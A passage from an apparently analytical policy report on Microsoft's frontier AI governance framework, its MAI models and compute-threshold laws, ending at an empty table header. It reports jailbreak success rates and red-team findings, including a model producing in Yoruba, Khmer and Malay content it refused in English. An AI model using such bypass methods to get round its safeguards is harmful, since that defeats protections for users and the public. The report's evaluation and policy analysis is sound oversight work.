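Microsoft has since become a serious developer of its own models. Microsoft AI, the division under Mustafa Suleyman, announced its first in-house models in August 2025, seven more in June 2026 and another seven that November. The two most relevant to the framework are MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, and MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which finds security flaws. Microsoft published test results for both, but neither model card gives a risk level under the framework. The omission is probably not a breach, because the framework may not have required a risk level for either model.

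### From screening to release

Microsoft revised its *Frontier Governance Framework* after a year. In the February 2026 version, the procedure covers models that are subject to frontier AI laws, such as the EU AI Act or California's Senate Bill 53. It also covers models, whether Microsoft's own or another company's, that Microsoft has fine-tuned using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

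Microsoft first screens these models for general ability, with benchmarks for skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. The benchmarks must be hard enough that the best models typically score below 70%. Microsoft screens each model during and after pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text), after later training and before deployment. It then repeats the screening at least every six months.

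Microsoft's framework is based on the idea that a model needs strong general abilities before it can give expert help with a weapon or an attack, so a test that takes fairly few resources can clear most models. Only a model that shows "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment of specific dangers. Using the resources a realistic attacker would have, testers try to draw out the model's full ability, for example by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task or connecting it to useful tools. They also record any doubts about their methods. Microsoft then gives the model one of four ratings for each danger.

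| Rating | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Refuses, or gives only public information | Gathers public information but can't plan an attack | Does a few basic tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates phishing or the choice of targets for a low-skilled attacker | Does a few hours' work but needs a person when things go wrong |
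| High | Meaningfully helps an expert with a new threat, or a science graduate with a known one | Meaningfully helps a low-to-medium-skilled attacker cause major disruption | Does several days' varied work alone, or the vast majority of coding at expert level |
| Critical | Meaningfully helps an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | Helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major flaws, or an expert team beat hardened targets | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the human cost |

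Under its ordinary AI rules, Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium. A model rated high requires security that protects against most cybercrime groups and insiders, including encrypted weights and mock attempts to steal them. It also requires safety measures such as refusals, monitoring and early release to trusted users. A model rated critical requires the strongest security, which Microsoft acknowledges needs more work before it will be effective.

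After adding safeguards, Microsoft tests the model again and can release it only if every rating is medium or low. If Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until better safeguards exist. This is one of the clearest promises to halt among the frameworks of the less-watched companies.

The procedure suits weapons risks better than autonomy risks. A model can refuse to discuss nerve agents and still be useful, but it can't refuse several days' worth of coding if customers are paying for that work. Microsoft doesn't explain how safeguards would bring a highly autonomous model down to medium. It might have to argue that monitoring is enough, even though the thresholds are based on what the model can do.

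The ratings can also drift, because Microsoft may consider how much a model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if people can freely download an equally dangerous one. But each more dangerous open model, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, could make Microsoft's next model look safer by comparison.

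The executives responsible for Microsoft's AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Staff must make the case to them that the risks are medium or low, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards allow a secure release. The same executives also judge whether staff assessed the model in good faith. The framework provides for internal audit and board oversight, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve a release.

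Microsoft's framework does not cover OpenAI models that Microsoft puts into products without heavy fine-tuning. It would probably not apply if Microsoft repeated its reported 2022 test of GPT-4 in India with a new OpenAI model.

### What changed in February 2026

The 2026 version is better than the first on who does the testing and what Microsoft discloses about its revisions, but worse on when the company has to test. The table compares the main clauses.

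| Clause | February 2025 | February 2026 | Effect on the promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which models Microsoft screens | Models aimed at or expected to reach the frontier, and any pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations | Models that frontier AI laws cover | Mixed |
| Fine-tuned models | No separate rule | Covered if fine-tuning used over a third of the original computing power | Stronger |
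| Timing of the screening | During and after pre-training, and before deployment | Also after later training | Stronger |
| What triggers deeper tests | "Frontier capabilities", with a definition | "Frontier capabilities", with no definition | Weaker |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, without thresholds | Slightly stronger |
| Outside evaluators | Involved "as appropriate" | Microsoft engages them in ways that fit the model's risks | Stronger |
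| Repeat of deeper tests | At least every six months | After material changes to the model's risks | Weaker |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Weaker |
| Publication of revisions | Where appropriate | Within 30 days if material | Stronger |
| Pause if safeguards fail | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |

The new scope rule widens Microsoft's coverage in one respect and narrows it in another. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old limit, so the new rule can cover models trained with less computing power. But Microsoft has dropped its promise to screen any model it was optimizing for frontier capabilities, however little computing power it used, even though it warned in 2025 that computing power was an imperfect guide to ability. The scope of Microsoft's voluntary promise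 now also depends on laws that governments could narrow or repeal.

The missing definition of frontier capabilities may matter more. In 2025 Microsoft defined these as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one area of general ability, or better performance than those models in most areas. This test was demanding and arguably the wrong one, because the danger thresholds don't depend on what rivals can do. OpenAI treats its GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology, so a later model could trail the leaders and still give dangerous help. Without the definition, Microsoft can use a better test, but outsiders can no longer tell when a model should have had the deeper assessment.

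Dropping the six-monthly deeper tests is easier to defend. A released model's weights don't change by themselves, and Microsoft still repeats the general screening every six months. But people find new ways to get more capability out of an old model, and deeper tests on the original schedule would have shown directly whether those methods had made it more dangerous.

The best change in the new version is that experts independent of the team that built the model now decide whether to involve third parties. Microsoft will disclose the third parties' role "where applicable", though they may still only review tests that Microsoft ran. The new version also describes how Microsoft works out possible attack scenarios and searches for new dangers, which addresses risk identification, Microsoft's weakest area in SaferAI's grading.

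Microsoft's framework lists loss of control and harmful manipulation, but Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for both and what level of risk to accept, so neither can yet produce a high rating.

In a change log, Microsoft gives some of the reasons the Seoul text requires, explaining that it adjusted two schedules to match regulations and industry standards. The log doesn't mention that both schedules became less frequent, or that Microsoft removed the definition. Still, unlike several leading laboratories, Microsoft retained its promise to pause.

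### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI launched MAI-Thinking-1 for selected customers in June 2026. It later opened the model in public preview, according to its *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*. At the launch, the company promised a technical report that would give "a full and transparent understanding" of how it had built the model (*Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026).

Microsoft AI's report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) contains a lot of safety testing, but in the passage on independent red-teaming, Microsoft AI states that structured tests for dangerous capabilities and uplift "are out of scope for this release". Tests of this kind would show whether a model had reached a high rating for weapons or cyberattacks under Microsoft's framework.

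The tests Microsoft AI did run mostly measure whether the model refuses. One used about 9,500 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single simple change to the request | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several techniques combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
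| Attacks that adapt or run over several turns | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 did about as well as rival models, whose results include the extra filters their providers run. But more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks on it succeeded, and Microsoft AI chose not to run structured tests of how dangerous the resulting help could be.

The company's internal red-teamers also tried more than 2,170 scenarios, each lasting five to ten turns. Successful attacks across the priority areas fell by about 22% after Microsoft AI's fixes. Microsoft's separate AI Red Team and outside vendors found that the model produced content in languages such as Yoruba, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to produce in English. Microsoft AI added training data in those languages and reports that this closed a significant part of the gap.

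This is useful work, and Microsoft AI is frank about the weaknesses. It also acknowledges that its internal red-teaming did not cover tool use by AI agents, although it advertises the model for agentic coding. In the model's catalogue entry, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft warns that it has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous work with untrusted content without supervision by a person or other controls.

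Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* adds almost nothing. It refers readers to the technical report for safety and performance results. Six fields, including the acceptable use policy and the summary of training data, contain only "The provider has not supplied this information."

### Did the framework apply to MAI-Thinking-1?

A rough calculation suggests that MAI-Thinking-1 was just below the EU's limit of 10^25 training operations. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter (the numbers the model uses to process any one piece of text) and each token, or word fragment, of training data. The model has about 35 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning (later practice on tasks), which comes to about 7 × 10^24 operations. Reinforcement learning would have had to add over 40% to that figure to reach the limit, which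 is possible, but Microsoft AI doesn't give a total.

Under the 2025 wording, Microsoft would have found it harder to exclude the model from the framework's scope. Microsoft AI's launch post, *Building a hill-climbing machine*, calls the model a flagship and describes the company's job as "to push the frontier". That sounds like a team optimizing for frontier capabilities. The February revision may therefore have removed the flagship from scope four months before it launched.

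MAI-Thinking-1 might not have needed the deeper assessment anyway. Of the eight science, mathematics and coding benchmarks in Microsoft AI's main comparison, only SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, was still hard enough for the framework's screening. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% on it, the lowest of the six models with a result, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored highest at 58.6%. Microsoft AI writes that its model "does not lead the field".

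Under the framework, Microsoft promises to publish the risk classification of a model that has been through the deeper assessment, but not a list of models that entered the procedure or the results of the first screening. The public record would look the same whether Microsoft screened MAI-Thinking-1 properly and cleared it or decided that the rules didn't apply.

Amazon published dangerous-capability results for Nova Premier, which also trailed the leading models. Microsoft had no clear duty to do the same for its flagship, but its users know less about that model's dangers than Amazon's customers knew about Nova Premier's.

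Microsoft has published less about some of its less prominent models. It had not published a separate model card for MAI-Vision-1, an image-understanding model, by July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. The framework probably didn't require one, since it concerns advanced general-purpose abilities.

### The cyber models

Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash on 27 July 2026. It was derived from MAI-Thinking-1 through a smaller coding model, according to Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), and has only 5 billion active parameters. It works inside MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding and fixing software flaws.

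The framework could miss a model like this, which is too small to do well on a broad screening test but could be dangerous in one area because of its specialized training. The rule on fine-tuning applies only if the extra training used more than a third of the original computing power, and a model can become much better at hacking with less than that.

In practice Microsoft tested it much more thoroughly than its flagship. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes four parts:

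1. The AI Red Team measured skills such as writing malware, finding flaws in critical infrastructure and building complete attacks, on a network cut off from the internet.
2. An automated system drew on more than a million multi-turn conversations to try to get past the safeguards.
3. Security experts tested the model by hand, including in realistic workflows with people involved.
4. An outside organization did its own assessment and reported no critical-severity findings.

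This closely resembles the framework's deeper assessment, although Microsoft AI does not mention the framework in the card or give a rating for cyberattacks. It also doesn't name the outside organization. Microsoft had made testing agreements with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute in May, but readers of the card can't tell whether either was involved. "No critical-severity findings" also doesn't rule out findings that were less severe but still serious.

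The card does include some scores. The model solved no tasks in ExploitGym, the attack-building test on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 130. It scored 31.4% on CVEBench, a test of exploiting real flaws in web applications. MDASH's score on CyberGym rose from 88.4% to 95.95% when the model replaced 80% of the models in that system, but the other models also contributed to the result.

Based on these numbers, the model appears better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which is what a defender would want. But the numbers aren't enough to establish a rating. Microsoft AI ran the benchmarks on the release version, which it had trained not to carry out offensive tasks, so the zeros may partly reflect refusals. The framework calls for testers to draw out the model's full ability, but the card doesn't give separate scores from the experts who tried to do this.

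Microsoft also took sensible precautions with the release. It gives access only to approved MDASH customers, monitors how they use the model, and trained the model to forget content that could help with weapons. A model with a high rating would need measures much like these. Microsoft could have released the model in the same way and added one line to the model card giving its rating.

Its successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, makes that line more important. In November, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reported that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of finding real flaws, at less than 2% of the cost per task. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), a page in a software directory, gives the scores as 92.3% for Microsoft's model and 91.5% for OpenAI's, with different reasoning budgets for the two. Microsoft left out 92 of the 905 tasks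 because they overlapped with its model's training data.

The new model is due in Microsoft's security products from mid-December 2026. If a small, cheap model can match a leading one at finding flaws, general ability is no longer a safe way to decide which models need cyber tests. Microsoft has said it intends to move towards screening for the dangers directly, and its cyber models are a good reason to do so now.

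### MAI-Base-2

MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft had only partly trained by October 2026, will probably be the clearest test of the framework. It has 80 billion active parameters, more than twice as many as MAI-Thinking-1. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the computing power, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which cites Business Insider.

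MAI-Base-2 would exceed the EU's compute limit after training on about 21 trillion tokens. Microsoft trained the model's much smaller predecessor on more than 33 trillion, so MAI-Base-2 is very likely in scope. It would need about 208 trillion tokens to reach the automatic limit of 10^26 operations in the 2025 version of Microsoft's framework, so the new rule is stricter in this case.

Microsoft finished pre-training the model in October, so under the framework it should already have screened the model at least twice. It doesn't have to publish the results, but if the model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft must do the deeper assessment and make the risk classification public. Suleyman's comparison suggests that the model might show such capabilities, but OpenAI had already released the newer GPT-6 Astra by then. Microsoft could argue that beating GPT-5.6 no longer counts as reaching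 the frontier, and since February its framework has had no definition to settle the question.

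## Whether the promises and laws reach developers behind the frontier

Many safety promises apply only to the most capable models in the world, and most of the less-watched companies could argue that their models fall short of that frontier. A company that stays a year behind might never have to keep these promises, depending on what each one compares its models with.

### Three kinds of trigger

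An industry-relative trigger compares a model with the best models anyone has. An own-best trigger compares a model with the company's previous best. An absolute trigger is a fixed level of ability or amount of training computation, regardless of what other models can do.

Suppose a developer's models trail the leader's by twelve months, the leader's models gain 10 points every six months on some scale of general ability, and a model becomes dangerous at 100 points. The table shows when each kind of trigger would apply to the trailing developer.

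| Month | Leader's new model | Trailing developer's new model | Industry-relative | Own-best | Absolute, at 100 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 80 | No | Yes | No |
| 6 | 110 | 90 | No | Yes | No |
| 12 | 120 | 100 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 18 | 130 | 110 | No | Yes | Yes |

The industry-relative trigger never fires, even in month 12, when the developer releases a model as capable as the leader's dangerous model from a year earlier. It would fire only if the leader stalled or the developer caught up. The own-best trigger fires at every new flagship, including the harmless ones at 80 and 90 points. The absolute trigger fires once the developer's model is dangerous, a year after it fired for the leader.

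An own-best trigger can still miss a small specialist such as MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which set no company record for general ability.

The pledges and frameworks use all three kinds, often one after another.

| Document | What brings it into effect | Kind of trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | A model beats the industry frontier | Industry-relative |
| White House commitments, September 2023 | A model beats the company's own best | Own-best |
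| Seoul commitments | A model matches the most advanced ones, then reaches a threshold the company has set | Industry-relative, then usually absolute |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Frontier AI laws cover the model, then it shows "frontier capabilities" | Absolute, then undefined |
| Amazon, 2025 | The model is a "frontier model", then reaches a capability threshold | Undefined, then mostly absolute |
| Cohere, 2025 | Any new model, which must not be worse than earlier ones | Comparison with the company's own models |
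| Naver, 2024 | The system is among the most capable, with extra tests if its ability grows sixfold | Industry-relative, then relative to its own past |
| G42, 2025 | The model reaches a biological or cyber threshold | Absolute |

Every commitment in the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, applies only to frontier AI. A company whose models never qualify could therefore set an excellent absolute threshold for biological weapons and still have no obligation to test against it. The text also doesn't specify whether models that a laboratory keeps for its own use count among "the most advanced". If they do, a developer behind the frontier would need an even more capable model to qualify.

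Amazon went beyond this minimum when it tested Nova Premier, which trailed its rivals.

The July 2023 wording is harder to classify than the table suggests. It refers to the "current" industry frontier and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. "Current" could mean at the time of each release, so that the threshold keeps moving, or as of July 2023, which would fix it at about the level of GPT-4. Every serious developer passed that level long ago. The named models fit the fixed reading better. On that reading, MAI-Thinking-1 is almost certainly in scope, and Microsoft's decision to leave out structured tests for dangerous capabilities is harder to reconcile with its promise to red-team for biological and chemical risks.

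### How far behind they are

No single number describes how far a developer trails, because the gap depends on the test.

Amazon's biology results suggest that its models are about a year behind the frontier. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* lists older scores on BioLP-bench, one of the biology tests Amazon ran. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 20%, and Amazon's Nova Premier scored 23% eleven months later. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 33%. A year after that, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 24%, though Lite is not the strongest model in its family.

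Z.ai is closer to the frontier in hacking. Its GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 did much worse than Claude Fable 5 on ExploitGym.

Mistral's Large 4 came close to Claude Opus 4.7's Cybench score several months later. But both scores were near the test's maximum, so the models' abilities could differ much more than their scores do.

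The evidence for South Korea doesn't show how many months its developers are behind the frontier, because Naver's comparison with GPT-5.1 was about customer service. Microsoft's MAI Cyber 2 Flash, by contrast, matches the leading models at finding software flaws, but a trigger based on overall ability relative to the industry would miss this.

Some models behind the frontier have already reached capability levels at which the leading developers added protections. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their strongest hacking models to registered organizations, while anyone can download GLM-5.3. Amazon, which is also behind the frontier, had to add safeguards to keep its models from helping with radiological weapons.

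The evidence on biology is weaker. CAISI didn't check whether GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive questions were correct. Nova Premier's above-expert score on a virology test justifies examining trailing models more closely, but it doesn't prove that they are dangerous.

### How much risk a trailing model adds

Trailing developers can argue that their models add little risk, because withholding a weaker model protects nobody if a criminal can already use a stronger one. Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks both incorporate some version of this argument by taking into account what people can already do with existing tools.

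The argument is strong when the better model is just as easy to misuse. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack would gain little from Naver's downloadable 32B model when they could download GLM-5.3 instead. Requiring Naver to run an expensive uplift study on its model would probably waste money.

The argument that a trailing model adds little risk because better models already exist is much weaker when the better models refuse to help. Mistral's Large 4, for example, did well on a hacking test that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused to do. The trailing model is more useful to an attacker who can't get around a refusal. A fair estimate of added risk would therefore compare a new model with the strongest model an attacker could get to help, which may be much weaker than the strongest model in existence.

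Mistral and Z.ai also can't recall released weights if a model turns out to be more dangerous than they thought. Each open release raises the baseline for the next developer, so successive companies could add a lot of risk in small steps.

The year of delay is valuable in cybersecurity because software maintainers can use the leader's model to find and fix flaws before the trailing model arrives. It probably helps much less in biology, because human bodies can't be patched as software can, and stockpiling vaccines or improving the screening of DNA orders takes more than a year. The added-risk argument therefore justifies more relaxed rules for hacking than for biological weapons.

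A company behind the frontier can also use what Anthropic or OpenAI found to prepare, a warning the leader never had. It needs early tests less than a leader does, but its lack of a plan is harder to excuse.

### A framework for developers behind the frontier

The METR draft with the BioLP-bench scores offers a cheap solution. A developer starts with "pre-frontier measures", which consist mostly of inexpensive tests, and it can stay with them as long as three conditions hold:

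1. Its models score below a set of fixed marks on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The draft suggests setting these conservatively below the best scores of early 2024.
2. Its models score well below both human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on simple tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
3. It has not specially trained its models on chemical or biological data, such as gene sequences.

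If any of these fails, the full "frontier measures" start at once. The developer must then test thoroughly for dangerous abilities and secure its weights according to the results. It must also halt development if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security is good enough. It must repeat these tests every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective compute (raw computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last one it tested.

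This absolute trigger includes an early warning. The developer forecasts how much more training would push its model past the thresholds, shares the forecast with an outside auditor every three to six months, and publishes the model's scores with each release. The third condition would catch a specialized biology model that G42's comparison of benchmark scores could miss.

METR left the cutoffs blank, but its reference scores show roughly where they might go. A cutoff "substantially lower" than the early-2024 leaders on BioLP-bench would have to be under GPT-4o's 20%, although GPT-4o came slightly later. Amazon's Nova Pro, at 10–11%, might have fallen below the cutoff, but Nova Premier, at 23%, would not have, and Amazon did give it a fuller evaluation. Mistral's Large 4 and GLM-5.3 are far above any such cutoff for hacking. Naver, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute are better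 candidates for the lighter track, and the first step would require little more of them than running a few public benchmarks.

The draft also reduces the work required on the full track. A developer may sometimes show that its model lacks an ability by comparing it with another company's model that has already been through the tests. G42 uses the same idea. This works only if leading developers publish results in enough detail for comparison, so their transparency makes safety work easier for the developers behind them.

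METR's *Published company policies* describes its drafts as illustrations and does not recommend them as they stand. The main weakness of this draft is that its fixed threshold becomes outdated. A threshold based on early 2024 now covers models more than two years behind the leaders, some of which are surely harmless. But that error leads to an unnecessary round of tests, while a threshold set relative to the industry can miss a dangerous model altogether.

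### Which laws have an absolute trigger

Legislators have mostly chosen absolute triggers based on training compute. The table gives the lines at which a developer's duties on severe risk begin.

| Law | Training operations | Annual revenue | In force | Less-watched companies it could plausibly cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | No minimum | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Z.ai |
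| California's Senate Bill 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million for the duty to have a framework | January 2026 | Amazon, Microsoft |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | January 2027 | Amazon, Microsoft |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | No minimum for the safety duties | January 2026 | Possibly Amazon or Microsoft, but probably not Naver or Samsung |

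Compute is easier to measure than danger, but a compute threshold favors developers who come later. In the example, if the leader used 2 × 10^26 operations to build its 100-point model, the trailing developer would need fewer a year later because training methods improve. If it needed only a quarter as many, the ratio Suleyman gave for MAI-Base-2, it would use 5 × 10^25 operations. Its model would be as dangerous as the leader's was and would fall under the EU law, but not under the laws of California, New York or South Korea.

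Compute thresholds are less likely to cover very small models. A model that uses 5 billion parameters per token, like MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, would need to train on over 300 trillion tokens to reach even the EU's threshold.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or reach. In either case, the developer must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties still apply if the developer releases the weights openly.

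Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories, but none of the Korean, Gulf or Chinese companies. The Code's safety chapter concerns only the few developers with a model above the line, so a company can sign the Code without having one. The law still applies to companies that don't sign, and 高 (2026) points out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that it covers providers based outside the EU if they supply its market.

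The safety chapter includes much of what the companies promised in Seoul. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer must write a framework with measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and forecast when they will reach it. It may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. It must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of completing it, but has to publish a summary at most.

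The Code also accepts part of the added-risk argument. If a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, its developer has lighter duties, for example on publishing summaries and giving outside evaluators access. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which follows the Code closely, likewise does not require strong protection of the weights for a model weaker than one that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 may therefore have reduced the security duties of every developer with a weaker model.

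Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 was probably just under the threshold, but its next model, MAI-Base-2, should be well over it. Under the Commission guidelines quoted in the METR draft, anything a developer later builds from the same training run counts as part of the same model. A small hacking model derived from MAI-Base-2 could therefore be covered, although it would be far too small to qualify on its own.

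Mistral and Z.ai are likely candidates for having trained a model with at least 10^25 operations, because their models compete near the top. However, a model's ability is only a rough guide to its training compute, as MAI-Thinking-1 shows. Naver is less likely. Even if its 32B model uses all its parameters for every token, it would have needed about 52 trillion tokens of training to reach that threshold.

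The compliance deadline also depends on the release date. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which gave Nova Premier more than two years, and Amazon decided to retire it within that time. Mistral's Large 4 and GLM-5.3 came out after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect and have no such delay.

### Enforcement in Europe so far

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure is the limit, which for a company of Z.ai's size is €15 million, about a sixth of its 2025 revenue.

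The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions on their safety duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that these questions covered protection against theft, the access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright.

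Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would not say which companies had received requests. She told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models got them, but others did not because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Mistral was among the companies that did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had written to them. A company that ignores a request gets another, and can then be fined for not answering.

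*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's later questions went to leading developers. By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. This focus is sensible for a small team, as the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). But it suggests that Mistral or Z.ai will get less attention unless something goes wrong.

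In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. This matters most for developers close to the threshold of 10^25 operations. OpenAI's flagship is clearly above it, but outsiders can only estimate whether MAI-Thinking-1 is.

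### California, New York and South Korea

California's Senate Bill 53 turns the central Seoul promise into a legal duty for the largest developers. A company must publish a safety framework and follow it if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold don't need a framework, but they must still report on each new frontier model and on critical incidents.

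Microsoft and Amazon have far more revenue than the law requires, so they could fall outside it only by using too little compute. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 used about a fourteenth of the necessary amount. It is less clear whether Amazon's Ergo meets the compute threshold. Suppose Amazon trained it on 30 trillion tokens. If Ergo used all 1.1 trillion of its parameters for each token, training would have taken about 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. If it used only a twentieth of them, as very large models often do, training would have taken about 10^25, which is below it. Microsoft and Amazon would also have no duties as developers under this law for the OpenAI and Anthropic models they only distribute.

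Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, which is below California's revenue threshold, so the state can't require a framework from it in 2026, however capable GLM-5.3 is. The threshold protects small companies from paperwork they can't afford, but revenue is a poor proxy for danger when a small company releases the strongest open model.

The law's coverage could change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices California faces in implementing the law, along with how detailed the frameworks should be. The approach lets companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims, and uses the evidence for later rules. If trailing developers are exempt, that evidence will come almost entirely from the companies that researchers already watch.

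The most visible action in California also concerns a leading developer. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over incidents involving its models, including one at the AI platform Hugging Face. The department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

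Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to the California law, and it uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and endorses this as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

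South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to respond to safety incidents. Naver's 32B model would have needed more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, and a Samsung model that fits on a phone is even further below it. The Act's rules on high-impact uses do affect Naver, which helps explain why the company's 2026 framework concentrates on services and leaves out loss of control.

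Fines under the Korean law are also small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose them for at least the first year. For Naver and Samsung, the Seoul commitments are therefore still the only rules that call for a severe-risk threshold.

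## Which companies ratings and watchdogs leave out

Regulators in Brussels and California have so far put most of their questions to the leading developers, and the organizations that rate AI companies on safety also concentrate on them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta appear in all five of the main outside checks, while MiniMax and 01.AI appear in none.

Earlier sections described SaferAI's grades for published frameworks and the study that scored companies on their White House promises. The other three checks are the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index; AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman runs alone; and the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which the watchdog nonprofit Midas Project (2025) launched just after the Seoul deadline.

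| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Seoul Commitment Tracker, February 2025 | SaferAI's study, March 2026 | White House study, evidence to December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Naver | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
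| Samsung | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| G42 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| MiniMax | No | No | No | No | No |
| 01.AI | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of these checks are out of date. Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch in September 2025. Some time after June 2025, the Midas Project still described its tracker as covering sixteen organizations, although four more companies had signed the Seoul commitments in a second round. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, publishes a new index about every six months, and it reports that SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026.

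METR's list of published frameworks does include MiniMax and 01.AI, but it doesn't track whether companies follow what they publish.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open developers are about their models. The Future of Life Institute mentions the index's October 2023 and May 2024 editions, which came too early to show which developers had published a safety framework by February 2025.

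### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

In the fourth edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research, press reports and a survey.

Seven outside experts then did the grading, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China. Each graded the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades into an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

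| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
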